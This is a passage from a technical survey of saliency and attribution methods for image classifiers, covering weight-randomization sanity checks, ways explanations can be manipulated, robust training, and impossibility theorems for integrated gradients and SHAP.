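Adebayo and colleagues compared the attribution maps for Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM, whose maps had changed least in the weight test. When the researchers blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the maps from these two methods looked much the same.

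They also showed how a network can detect edges before any training. Their example has a single 3 by 3 filter, followed by a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect the pixel to active ReLUs. In an evenly lit area, the ReLUs are usually all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels have the same derivative. Near an edge, only some of the ReLUs are active, so the derivative changes.

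One row of pixels is enough to see this. Suppose the filter multiplies the left neighbour by 3, the pixel itself by 1 and the right neighbour by −2, and the row continues unchanged on both sides:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value entering the ReLU | 2 | 2 | 2 | −6 | −2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
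| Derivative | 2 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The derivative is 2 everywhere except around the step from 1 to 5, even though the filter weights are arbitrary. Not every filter responds to every edge, since if all three weights were 1, every ReLU would be on and the derivative would be 3 throughout. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in deeper networks. But their example shows that the convolutional architecture can produce outlines in a map, and that a viewer who sees the outline of a bird may wrongly credit it to what the network learned.

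### Dependence on the test images

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a map may stay the same for a good reason. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a correct map highlights it, and a map for a random network may highlight it too. ImageNet photographs often have a single centred object, which could have a similar effect. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random network would not single out:

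- **Half digits.** The network decides whether the bottom half of a digit is missing.
- **Added shapes.** Some images contain a rectangle or an empty circle as well as a digit. One network names the digit and another identifies the shape.
- **Paired photographs.** Two small photographs appear together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label.

In all three tasks, the guided maps of the trained networks differed clearly from those of random networks. For the pair with the espresso, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

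This refutes the strong claim that guided maps are independent of the network. It is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' account that guided maps depend on which units are active, since training can stop the baboon from activating later layers. It doesn't overturn the results for ordinary photographs, where the maps barely changed. The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores.

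### Flaws in the procedure

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) got conflicting results from two kinds of test. When they randomized the network's weights, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did badly. But when they blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, these methods predicted the drop in the network's output better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients did. The researchers found two weaknesses in the randomization test that could explain the conflict.

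The first is that the similarity measures reward noise. For two patches A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0. Maps of random numbers therefore get nearly the best possible result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may do well partly because its maps are noisy.

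Second, randomizing from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, and a good map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, the weak group's total then exceeds the strong group's only about 3% of the time. Networks such as ResNet-34 also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

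The same reasoning applies to dot-product attribution in a hidden layer. Randomizing only the layers above mixed4d changes the gradients but not the activations they multiply, so positions with strong activations will tend to keep large scores.

Zheng and colleagues doubt that strong activations explain why guided maps stay the same. They computed one map from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations and another from only the smallest 10% of its positive activations, and for the higher layers the two maps were almost identical. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test isn't decisive either, because it has the usual weaknesses of tests that alter the image. They conclude only that the weight test can show whether a map changes at all, and that it can't be used to rank methods whose maps do change.

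Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image and randomizes the network from the bottom up. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did worse than in the original test, while guided backpropagation hardly changed, as expected if noise had helped the gradient methods. But the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so this kind of noise explains only a small part of the gap.

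The second version randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map's scores become, using the entropy of their histogram. It ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. This ranking isn't dependable either, because no method did best on all the networks and datasets, and a control map of random numbers sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

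### What passing means

A map that passes the weight test depends on the network's weights, and a map that passes the label test depends on what the network learned from the labels. An edge detector fails both tests because its output stays the same when the weights or labels are randomized. Hedström and colleagues found that the maps from every attribution method they tested changed at least somewhat under randomization, so all the methods pass if a map only has to depend on the weights.

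Researchers sometimes infer more from this test than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which proposes an image classifier with built-in saliency maps, reports that its maps changed greatly after randomization and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The result supports only the claim that the maps depend on the weights. A program that generated random maps using the weights as the seed would also pass, because any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, yet its maps would contain no information about any pixel's contribution.

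The plain gradient passes too, although it can miss an input that matters when the network is saturated.

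## Changing the explanation while the prediction stays the same

Weight randomization exposes maps that stay the same when the network changes. A map can also change while the prediction stays the same, and researchers have caused this by slightly altering the image, fine-tuning the network, or adding the same quantity to all of its logits.

### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for invisible changes to a photograph that alter the map as much as possible but keep the predicted class. No colour value could change by more than a fixed amount, such as 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Their program took 300 small steps, each chosen to make the map less like the original. Among the images that still got the same class, it kept the one whose map had changed most. One version lowered the scores of the pixels that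 had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third raised the scores in a chosen region.

One experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. With the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients alike, adding random noise of size 8 left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. This figure overstates the effect of noise, because 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of a 224-by-224 image and the overall shape of the maps changed little. Changes designed to alter the map had a much larger effect. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to manipulate.

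Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They altered an image x into x* by minimising

‖map(x*) − target map‖² + γ × ‖output(x*) − output(x)‖²

where γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. The target was the map of another, randomly chosen photograph, so a picture of a dog could end up with the map of a cat. On VGG-16 they did this for six methods, including integrated gradients, with 100 photographs each. Every photograph kept its class, and the vector of outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

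The explanation can change while the prediction stays the same, and this has been traced to the curvature of the network's function. For example, let the output be max(x₁, x₂). The output is 5 at both (5, 4.99) and (4.99, 5), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. The points with an output of 5 form an L-shaped line, and the gradient is always perpendicular to that line, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) has the same problem, since its scores jump from (5, 0) to (0, 5).

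In a ReLU network, the surfaces of equal output consist of flat pieces that meet at such corners. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound for networks that use a rounded version of the ReLU, called softplus:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βz))

Softplus is nearly identical to a ReLU when β is large. In a network that uses softplus, the gradient, scaled to length 1, can't change by more than βC times the distance travelled along a surface of constant output, where C depends on the weights. This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show how much a given network's explanation maps will change.

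The bound suggests keeping the ReLUs for the prediction but computing the map with softplus and a small β, around 1. In the example, max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With softplus and β = 1, the gradients at the two points are about (0.5025, 0.4975) and (0.4975, 0.5025), so the jump disappears. On manipulated photographs, this smoothing recovered the original maps. Attacks aimed at the smoothed maps were also less effective than attacks aimed at the unsmoothed ones. SmoothGrad has a similar effect but needs 10 to 50 backward passes instead of one.

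However, the smoothed map is the gradient of a different function from the one that made the prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues note that at small β, gradient maps come to resemble guided backpropagation maps, which barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights. The smoothed maps may therefore be more stable partly because they depend less on the network.

### Fine-tuning the network

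Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, left the images alone and changed the weights. They continued the training of three ImageNet classifiers with an extra term in the loss:

classification loss + λ × penalty on the map

In one version, the penalty is the squared difference between the map and a fixed mask, which teaches the network to produce maps that highlight the frame of every image. These are the results for Grad-CAM, with success rates measured on 10,000 validation photographs:

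| Network | Maps successfully moved to the frame | Top-1 accuracy before | Top-1 accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 89.2% | 72.4% | 71.5% |
| ResNet50 | 97.3% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 81.8% | 74.4% | 73.7% |

Their manipulations all lowered accuracy, by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. They also tried to swap the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" in images that contained both. When they attacked LRP, the swap worked on VGG19 in about 95% of 200 test images, but never on DenseNet121. Manipulating LRP often altered the Grad-CAM maps too, while manipulating Grad-CAM had less effect on the other methods.

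Heo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had changed which image regions DenseNet121 relied on, in which case the new maps would be correct. They disturbed parts of the image in the order given by the old map, the new map, or chance. The old map's order had almost the same effect on the original and fine-tuned networks, so the fine-tuned network apparently still relied on the same regions. The new map's order had less effect than random order on both networks. This is good evidence that the new map was wrong, though it covers only one network and one manipulation.

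Someone might use this to hide a biased model. In another experiment, a network predicted people's incomes, and LRP gave high scores to race and sex. After fine-tuning, the network was about as accurate as before, but the scores no longer revealed the bias. An auditor who received only the second network could not compare its scores with the original ones. Grad-CAM had passed the randomization tests, so passing them does not protect a method against such manipulation.

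Methods that average gradients over many points seem harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy to get a convincing false map from SmoothGrad. They expect the same of other methods that combine gradients from several points, but their main experiments targeted only LRP, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a mathematical reason why fine-tuning can change a network's explanations so much while keeping its predictions the same. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. The outputs on real images fix the derivatives in directions that lead to other real images, but the derivatives in perpendicular directions can be anything. As a simple example, if the coin and the wall in CoinRun always appear together, the network's outputs are the same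 whether they contribute 1 and 1 or 3 and −1.

### Adding the same function to every logit

A third change alters the maps without affecting any probability, even for unrealistic images. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derive it from the softmax function. If we add the same function of the image, s(x), to the logit f_c of every class c, each exponential gains a factor of exp(s(x)), which cancels and leaves the original probability p_c:

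exp(f_c + s) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + s) = exp(s) × exp(f_c) / (exp(s) × Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)) = p_c

Adding the same differentiable function s(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities, and hence the training loss, unchanged for every image. But the gradient of the logit for class c becomes ∇f_c + ∇s, and choosing s can give this gradient any value at a given image. The image encoding stays the same, unlike in the constant-shift experiment of Kindermans and colleagues.

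For example, let the dog logit be 2x₁ and the cat logit x₂, and add s = −2x₁ + 5x₂ to both. At (1, 1) the gradients are:

| Output to explain | Gradient before | Gradient after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog logit | (2, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Cat logit | (0, 1) | (−2, 6) |
| Probability of dog | (0.39, −0.20) | (0.39, −0.20) |
| Dog logit minus cat logit | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

The map for the dog logit moves entirely from the first pixel to the second, although both networks make the same predictions with the same confidence.

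Integrated gradients has the same problem. Because the method is linear, the scores for a logit change by the integrated-gradients scores of s, and their total changes by s(x) − s(x′). Even the dot-product scores at GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer are exact only for the logit. Adding the same number to the weights that connect one channel to all 1,000 classes would change that channel's score for every class without changing any prediction. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered VGG19 in a similar way. The heatmaps for the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image for every class, while those for its probabilities stayed the same.

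Explaining the probability avoids the problem, as its gradient shows:

∇p_c = p_c × (∇f_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ)

Adding ∇s to every logit gradient doesn't change the resulting gradient, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so the ∇s in the first term cancels the ∇s in the sum. But the resulting gradient nearly vanishes when the network is confident. The difference between two logits equals log(p_a/p_b), so it also depends only on the probabilities, but it keeps growing as the network becomes more confident. However, it explains only why the network preferred one class to another, so the user has to choose a sensible alternative class.

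A common shift adds the same amount to all 1,000 class scores in a cell of the activation atlas, so it doesn't change the cell's label or the comparisons between pairs of classes. But it can change the map for a single class, such as "fireboat", because that map compares one class's scores across cells, and the shift may add more in some cells than in others.

An ordinary network hasn't had an arbitrary function added to it, and its logit maps often look sensible. The loss doesn't explain this, since it depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logits also come to reflect how typical an image is of its class, so their gradients follow the structure of real images. To test this, they trained one ResNet-18 to strengthen the connection and another to weaken it. The first network's gradients were better at picking out pixels that could be replaced without harming accuracy,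 and the second's were worse. Even when the test was run on the ordinary network, the first network's gradients picked out these pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients. A map can therefore be good at finding relevant pixels partly because it reflects what the class looks like, without showing how this particular network distinguishes that class from others.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, but the practical evidence is mixed. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods such as integrated gradients performed better on logits, while those based on class activation maps performed better on probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that the gradient of the loss can be manipulated. Adding a ripple of height 0.001 hardly changes the loss, but if the ripple oscillates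 10,000 times as fast as sin(x), it can change each derivative by up to 10.

### Unstable maps and unstable networks

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a changed map can still be correct. The gradient measures the network's sensitivity at a particular image, and it may be right both before and after the change. In that case, the network is fragile rather than the explanation. In the example of max(x₁, x₂), the output responds only to the first input at (5, 4.99) and only to the second at (4.99, 5).

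Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, argue that such instability can even be a sign of a robust network. If a network has several ways to recognise an object, it can switch between them when the image changes and still give the same answer. The max function is a simple example. Setting the larger input to zero lowers the output by only 0.01, so that input isn't essential, despite its score of 5. Buono and colleagues propose a measure of how far the internal computation shifts. An unstable map alone can't show that a network has useful backups, because irrelevant ripples in the function could equally cause the instability.

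This defence works for the plain gradient as a measure of sensitivity. It doesn't help a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to the diagnosis, if an invisible change to the scan would make the explanation point to another part. It also doesn't justify the fine-tuned maps of Heo and colleagues, which ranked regions worse than chance on the network they were meant to explain. With the common shift, the gradient correctly describes the logit, but part of what it describes has no effect on the prediction.

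### Training networks to have stable maps

Another remedy is to train the network so that small changes to an image no longer alter its attribution map. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) distinguishes this attribution robustness from prediction robustness, which requires only that the label stay the same. It also notes that training for prediction robustness can produce attribution robustness.

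Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, build the requirement into the loss with integrated gradients. They apply the method to the loss itself, along the line from a training image x to a slightly altered image x*, and minimise

loss(x) + λ × the largest value of Σᵢ |IGᵢ(x, x*)| over all x* near x

Each training step first searches for the x* that makes the sum large, then adjusts the weights. Because the sum uses absolute values, scores of 3 and −3 add up to 6 instead of cancelling and hiding a change in the map. Without the absolute values, completeness would make the sum equal loss(x*) − loss(x), and for λ = 1 the whole expression would become the largest loss near x. Minimising that is ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately altered images correctly.

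Chen and colleagues also tried a version that combines this penalty with adversarial training. On photographs of flowers, they attacked each network with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues and counted how many of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on altered images | Top pixels that stayed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% |
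| Adversarial | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% |
| Attribution penalty | 85.29% | 24.26% | 64.68% |
| Combined | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% |

Most of the gain in stability comes from adversarial training, which doesn't penalise the map directly. The attribution penalty alone gave a slightly lower rank correlation than adversarial training (0.759 against 0.778). The penalty was also hard to minimise. On handwritten digits it was still 10 to 20 when training stopped, compared with about 1 for the ordinary loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a robust attribution isn't necessarily correct. A network with the same gradient for every image would have a perfectly stable gradient map even if it classified badly.

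*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports a further drawback of adversarial training. It made maps more stable when noise was added to the image, but it worsened a second measure, the change in the map divided by the change in the logits. Adversarial training is meant to make outputs change less, which can raise this ratio even if the map is no less stable. As a remedy, the researchers insert a block near the start of the network that blurs each channel, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original activations. They reason that abrupt differences between neighbouring activations contribute to erratic gradients.

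On ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, the plain gradient gave these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Change in map relative to change in logits (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74 |
| Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 2.77 |

Smoothing recovered most of what adversarial training had lost on the second measure, but the result was no better than with ordinary training. A different filter that averages neighbouring activations equally reached 2.52 on ImageNette but didn't beat ordinary training on the other two datasets. Smoothing further improved stability under image noise. In a test that removed the highest-scoring pixels, the smoothed networks' gradient maps did at least as well as those of the other networks.

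Both kinds of training change the model being explained. The map of a retrained network may explain that network better, but it doesn't explain the original network's decisions. The map is useful only if people also use the retrained network, which is less accurate. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell by 25 to 30 percentage points on ImageNette and by about 10 on the other two datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images.

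Better-looking maps may keep users from noticing the loss of accuracy. Bhusal and colleagues showed maps for images from CIFAR-10 and the clothing set to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students' agreement that they trusted the classification was 2.02 for the ordinary network and 3.14 for the less accurate smoothed network.

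## What a complete attribution cannot tell about a model

Users often read an attribution score as a prediction of what happens when a feature changes, so it can mislead them even if nobody has altered the image or the network. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that any method satisfying completeness and linearity can do no better than guessing at such predictions in the worst case. Integrated gradients satisfies both conditions, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many orders of switching the features on.

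### The question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a doctor sees a positive score for blood pressure and wants to know whether a slightly higher blood pressure would raise the predicted risk. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test, where one hypothesis is that the output rises when the feature increases slightly and the other is that it doesn't. The doctor doesn't know the model's formula, but sees the scores and applies a rule such as "answer yes if the score is positive". The rule may use the scores of all the features, and it may include a random choice.

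Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

- **Sensitivity** is the probability that the rule answers yes when the output does rise, for the model on which this probability is lowest.
- **Specificity** is the probability that it answers no when the output doesn't rise, again for the worst model.

A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1, which sum to 2. A rule that ignores the scores and answers yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to 1. The theorem states that for every rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method,

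sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The result needs two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be moderately rich. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces are sufficient, so ReLU networks qualify. Second, the baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues also apply the framework to detecting whether a model responds to a spurious feature and to recourse, such as telling a rejected loan applicant what to change.

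### Different slopes, same score

One feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and compare four functions made of straight pieces:

| Output at 0, 1 and 2 | Integrated gradients | Slope at 2 | Gradient times input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1.5, 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, −1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first function rises steadily, while the second rises to 1.5 and then falls to 1. Both get a score of 1, but increasing the input from 2 to 2.2 raises the first output to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.9 if the last piece continues. Asked whether this increase raises the output, a user who sees only the score must answer yes with the same probability p for both functions. The user is right with probability p for the first function and 1 − p for the second, so sensitivity and specificity can't sum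 to more than 1.

Every complete method would give the two functions the same score, because with one feature completeness fixes the score at the difference between the outputs at the baseline and the input. Knowing those outputs wouldn't distinguish the functions either, since they agree at both points. Just two ReLU units can compute the second function, as 1.5 × ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1).

### More than one feature

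With many features, completeness fixes only the total. If the method is also linear, the way it divides that total among the features doesn't reveal how the model behaves near the input. Given any model f, we can add a correction cⱼ(xⱼ) for each feature j that is zero near the input but has any value we choose at the baseline. The new model still behaves exactly like f near the input.

By linearity, the new scores are the old ones plus the scores of the corrections. Each correction depends on one feature only, so that feature gets the correction's whole change from baseline to input:

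new scoreⱼ = old scoreⱼ − cⱼ(x′ⱼ)

(This step also uses the dummy property, which says that a feature scores 0 if the correction ignores it.) We can therefore choose corrections that produce any list of scores without changing the model's behavior near the input.

For example, let f = x₁x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 2). Each feature has an integrated-gradients score of 2 and a slope of 2 at the input. Adding 2 × ReLU(1 − x₁) + 2 × ReLU(1 − x₂) to f doesn't change the slopes at (2, 2), because both terms are zero wherever x₁ and x₂ are above 1. But each term falls from 2 to 0 between the baseline and the input, which lowers each feature's score from 2 to 0. Raising either feature by 0.1 still raises the output by 0.2.

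Two models that behave in opposite ways near the input can receive the same list of scores in this way, and the argument about p then applies as before.

### Inferences that fail

A positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature raises the output, as the second function in the table shows. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a medical example with SHAP. For one patient, the prediction falls when age increases and all other features stay fixed, even though a plot of SHAP values for age that includes this patient seems to show that risk increases with age. The paper proposes attaching a plain-language card to each explanation to prevent such misreadings.

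A positive score doesn't even mean that the output responds to small changes. The third function is flat at the input, but its score is 1, which is what integrated gradients was designed to give for a saturated network. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that the same score can't both detect saturated features and report local insensitivity. If a feature must score 0 whenever it has no effect within some distance δ of the input, then the third function must score 0, while completeness requires a score of 1.

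Conversely, a feature with a score of 0 can still be relevant. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), which two of the inventors of integrated gradients co-wrote, states that "influential variables always get some attribution". The fourth function is a counterexample, because its output is rising at the input but has the same value there as at the baseline. The sensitivity axiom doesn't rule this out, since it applies only when the two outputs differ.

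The same paper also used integrated gradients to find which words in a question a network relied on, and then altered the questions. Changing high-scoring words changed the network's response, while changing low-scoring words did not. Scores can therefore be a good guide to what a particular network relies on, but the experiment was needed to establish that.

### Trained models

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a trained model may be nothing like the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in part by proving that for one simple class of models, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Such a figure can arise when the function between baseline and input consists of two straight pieces of equal length, whose slopes are independent random numbers that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The score has the sign of the two slopes' sum,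 but the behaviour at the input depends only on the second slope. The slopes have opposite signs half the time, and the first is steeper in half of those cases, so the score has the wrong sign a quarter of the time. With ten pieces and normally distributed slopes, it has the wrong sign about 40% of the time.

The score still does better than random guessing in these examples. This is possible because the examples, unlike the theorem, assume that steep reversals are no more likely than steady rises.

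They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. On the image datasets, every attribution method they tested performed close to chance. Ancona and colleagues similarly found that gradient-based methods often got the sign of a pixel's effect wrong on Inception v3. The image results are a bigger problem than the theorem for anyone who uses saliency maps to predict how an image classifier will respond to changes, because nobody chose these networks to make the methods fail. They don't settle whether the maps are useful for other purposes, such as finding the region of an image that a network relies on.

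### Asking the model directly

Someone who can compute gradients can also run the model, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running it once the question is clear. For the first two functions in the table, evaluating the model at 1.8 and 2.2 is enough. The first function outputs 0.9 and 1.1, and the second outputs 1.1 and 0.9.

If the question concerns a larger set of changes, the user can test a random sample of them. Suppose a fraction q of the possible changes would reveal the behaviour in question. The probability that n random tests include at least one of these is

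1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A 90% chance of success takes 230 tests if q is one in a hundred, and about 23,000 if q is one in ten thousand. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that their own example needs roughly 20,000 evaluations, and their formula gives about 22,000 for a sensitivity of 90%. Unlike the attribution scores, the answer improves with more computation.

Integrated gradients scores every pixel at once, while each set of queries answers only one question, so testing every input of GoogLeNet separately would take far longer. A sensible compromise is to use the scores to choose questions and queries to answer them. Carter and colleagues similarly used the activation atlas to choose a question, then tested it by pasting a baseball into photographs of whales.

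### Dividing a total and predicting a change

A defender of integrated gradients can reply that the theorem concerns a task the method was not designed for. Sundararajan and colleagues describe its purpose as distributing the output among the inputs, relative to a baseline. Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to separate the two tasks, and call scores for small changes "local" and scores relative to a baseline "global". On this view, 1 is the correct score for both of the first two functions, since the input accounted for a rise of 1 in each.

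The plain gradient does not show how much a feature's value contributed to the output. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) trained networks on a regression problem with known effects, and the gradient for the features with linear effects was close to 1 whatever their values.

The defence is most convincing when the user cares about the baseline itself. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) considers financial forecasts, such as those that US banks make for stress tests. A bank runs a forecast, updates its inputs, runs it again and has to explain why the result changed. The first run is the baseline and the second is the input. The shares must add up to the difference between the results, so the user needs completeness. The paper adds that the division still depends on the path between the two runs.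 The division also can't predict the result of a third run with different inputs.

When a photograph is compared with a black image, few people care about the total itself. They look at a map to learn what the network would do if something in the picture were different, and even if the defence is right, they can't learn that from the scores. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) makes a similar point about Shapley values, in answer to critics who said that these measure another kind of importance. It constructs classifiers in which a feature of "paramount importance" for a prediction has a Shapley value of 0, and argues that the usual justifications for a measure that allows this are wrong.

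Scores that divide a total also can't predict what happens when some features are removed. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) studies how large the errors must be. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the output is 1, and removing any set of features lowers it to 0. To predict this, the scores in every set would have to sum to 1, which is impossible. Integrated gradients gives each feature 1/3, so the predicted drop is too small by 2/3 for each single feature and by 1/3 for each pair, for a total error of 3 over all sets. Scores of 1/2 would reduce the total error to 2, the lowest possible, but they would violate completeness.

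For sums of two such products, *Sum-of-Parts* tests adding features to an empty input instead of removing them. It conjectures from computed examples that the smallest total error grows exponentially with the number of features, doubling about every 3.5 features. Even at that rate, the average error per set shrinks, because the number of sets doubles with every feature. To solve the problem, the paper scores groups of features. In the product above, a single group of all three features gets a score of 1, which correctly predicts the effect of removing the group. *Sum-of-Parts* also says that Bilodeau and colleagues suggest no way forward, but this overlooks their proposal to query the model.

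### What the gradient can answer

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which violates completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does answer the doctor's question if the change is small enough. How small depends on how fast the slope itself changes. Suppose the slope at the input is s > 0, and it changes by at most β per unit of distance. Then an increase of δ changes the output by at least

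sδ − βδ²/2

which is positive as long as δ is less than 2s/β. With a slope of 0.5 and β = 10, the user can trust the sign of the gradient for increases of up to 0.1. In a ReLU network the slope can jump, so no such β exists, but the gradient is exact until the next ReLU switches on or off.

This gives dot-product attribution an advantage over integrated gradients in hidden layers. A ReLU unit's activation is never negative, so when the unit is active, the product of its activation and its derivative has the same sign as the derivative. That sign shows whether a slightly stronger activation would raise or lower the logit. For a whole position, the dot product is the rate at which the logit changes as all the activations there increase by the same proportion. The hidden-layer version of integrated gradients has a known total but does not provide this information, because the theorem applies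 to activations as well as pixels.

### When the model is simple enough

Later theorems concern what a user must know about a model before an explanation of it becomes useful. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models that the user considers possible. The prediction for one data point rules out some of these, and the explanation may rule out more. The paper calls the explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for a random sample of other points.

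If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient and the prediction together determine it completely. But if the model may also have tiny ripples, the gradient is uninformative, because a ripple at the input can give it any value. The gradient is also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even with a limit on how steep they can be. It becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change, as in the formula above.

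The proof changes the function in a neighbourhood of the input small enough that a random sample will almost certainly miss it. The same construction works for integrated gradients when there are two or more features. The scores depend only on the function's values along one line and its gradients there, so changing the function inside a thin tube around that line can produce them, whatever values the function takes at the sampled points.

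Günther and colleagues' result for SHAP bears on the defence that attribution divides a total, because it shows that a correct division can reveal nothing about other predictions. In a model that adds up one separate function per feature, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly, measured from its average. They prove that SHAP is still uninformative for such models if the functions are decision trees of unlimited depth. The same is true of any finite number of explanations, so collecting SHAP values or gradients for thousands of data points doesn't solve the problem.

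These theorems use a strict standard, under which evidence counts only if it lets the user rule out possible functions with certainty. A thousand gradients that all point the same way would be good evidence about most real models, even though they rule out no possible function. The framework also covers only tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave images for future work. They accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for debugging and exploring data, but criticize legal and safety-critical uses.

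*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on rankings of features across models. If two features are strongly correlated, one accurate model may rely more on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then differ between them, so it can't also be stable unless it leaves the two features unranked. The proof assistant Lean has checked the theorem. But the paper wrongly credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist. Integrated gradients has both properties, and their result limits what a user can infer from the scores.

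A developer can make an explanation more useful by also publishing facts about the model, as Günther and colleagues suggest. For example, the developer might guarantee that increasing a feature never raises the output at some points and lowers it at others. That guarantee rules out the second function in the table, so a positive integrated-gradients score does mean that increasing the feature won't lower the output. The output may still stay flat, as it does for the third function.

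## Tests in which the relevant part of the image is known

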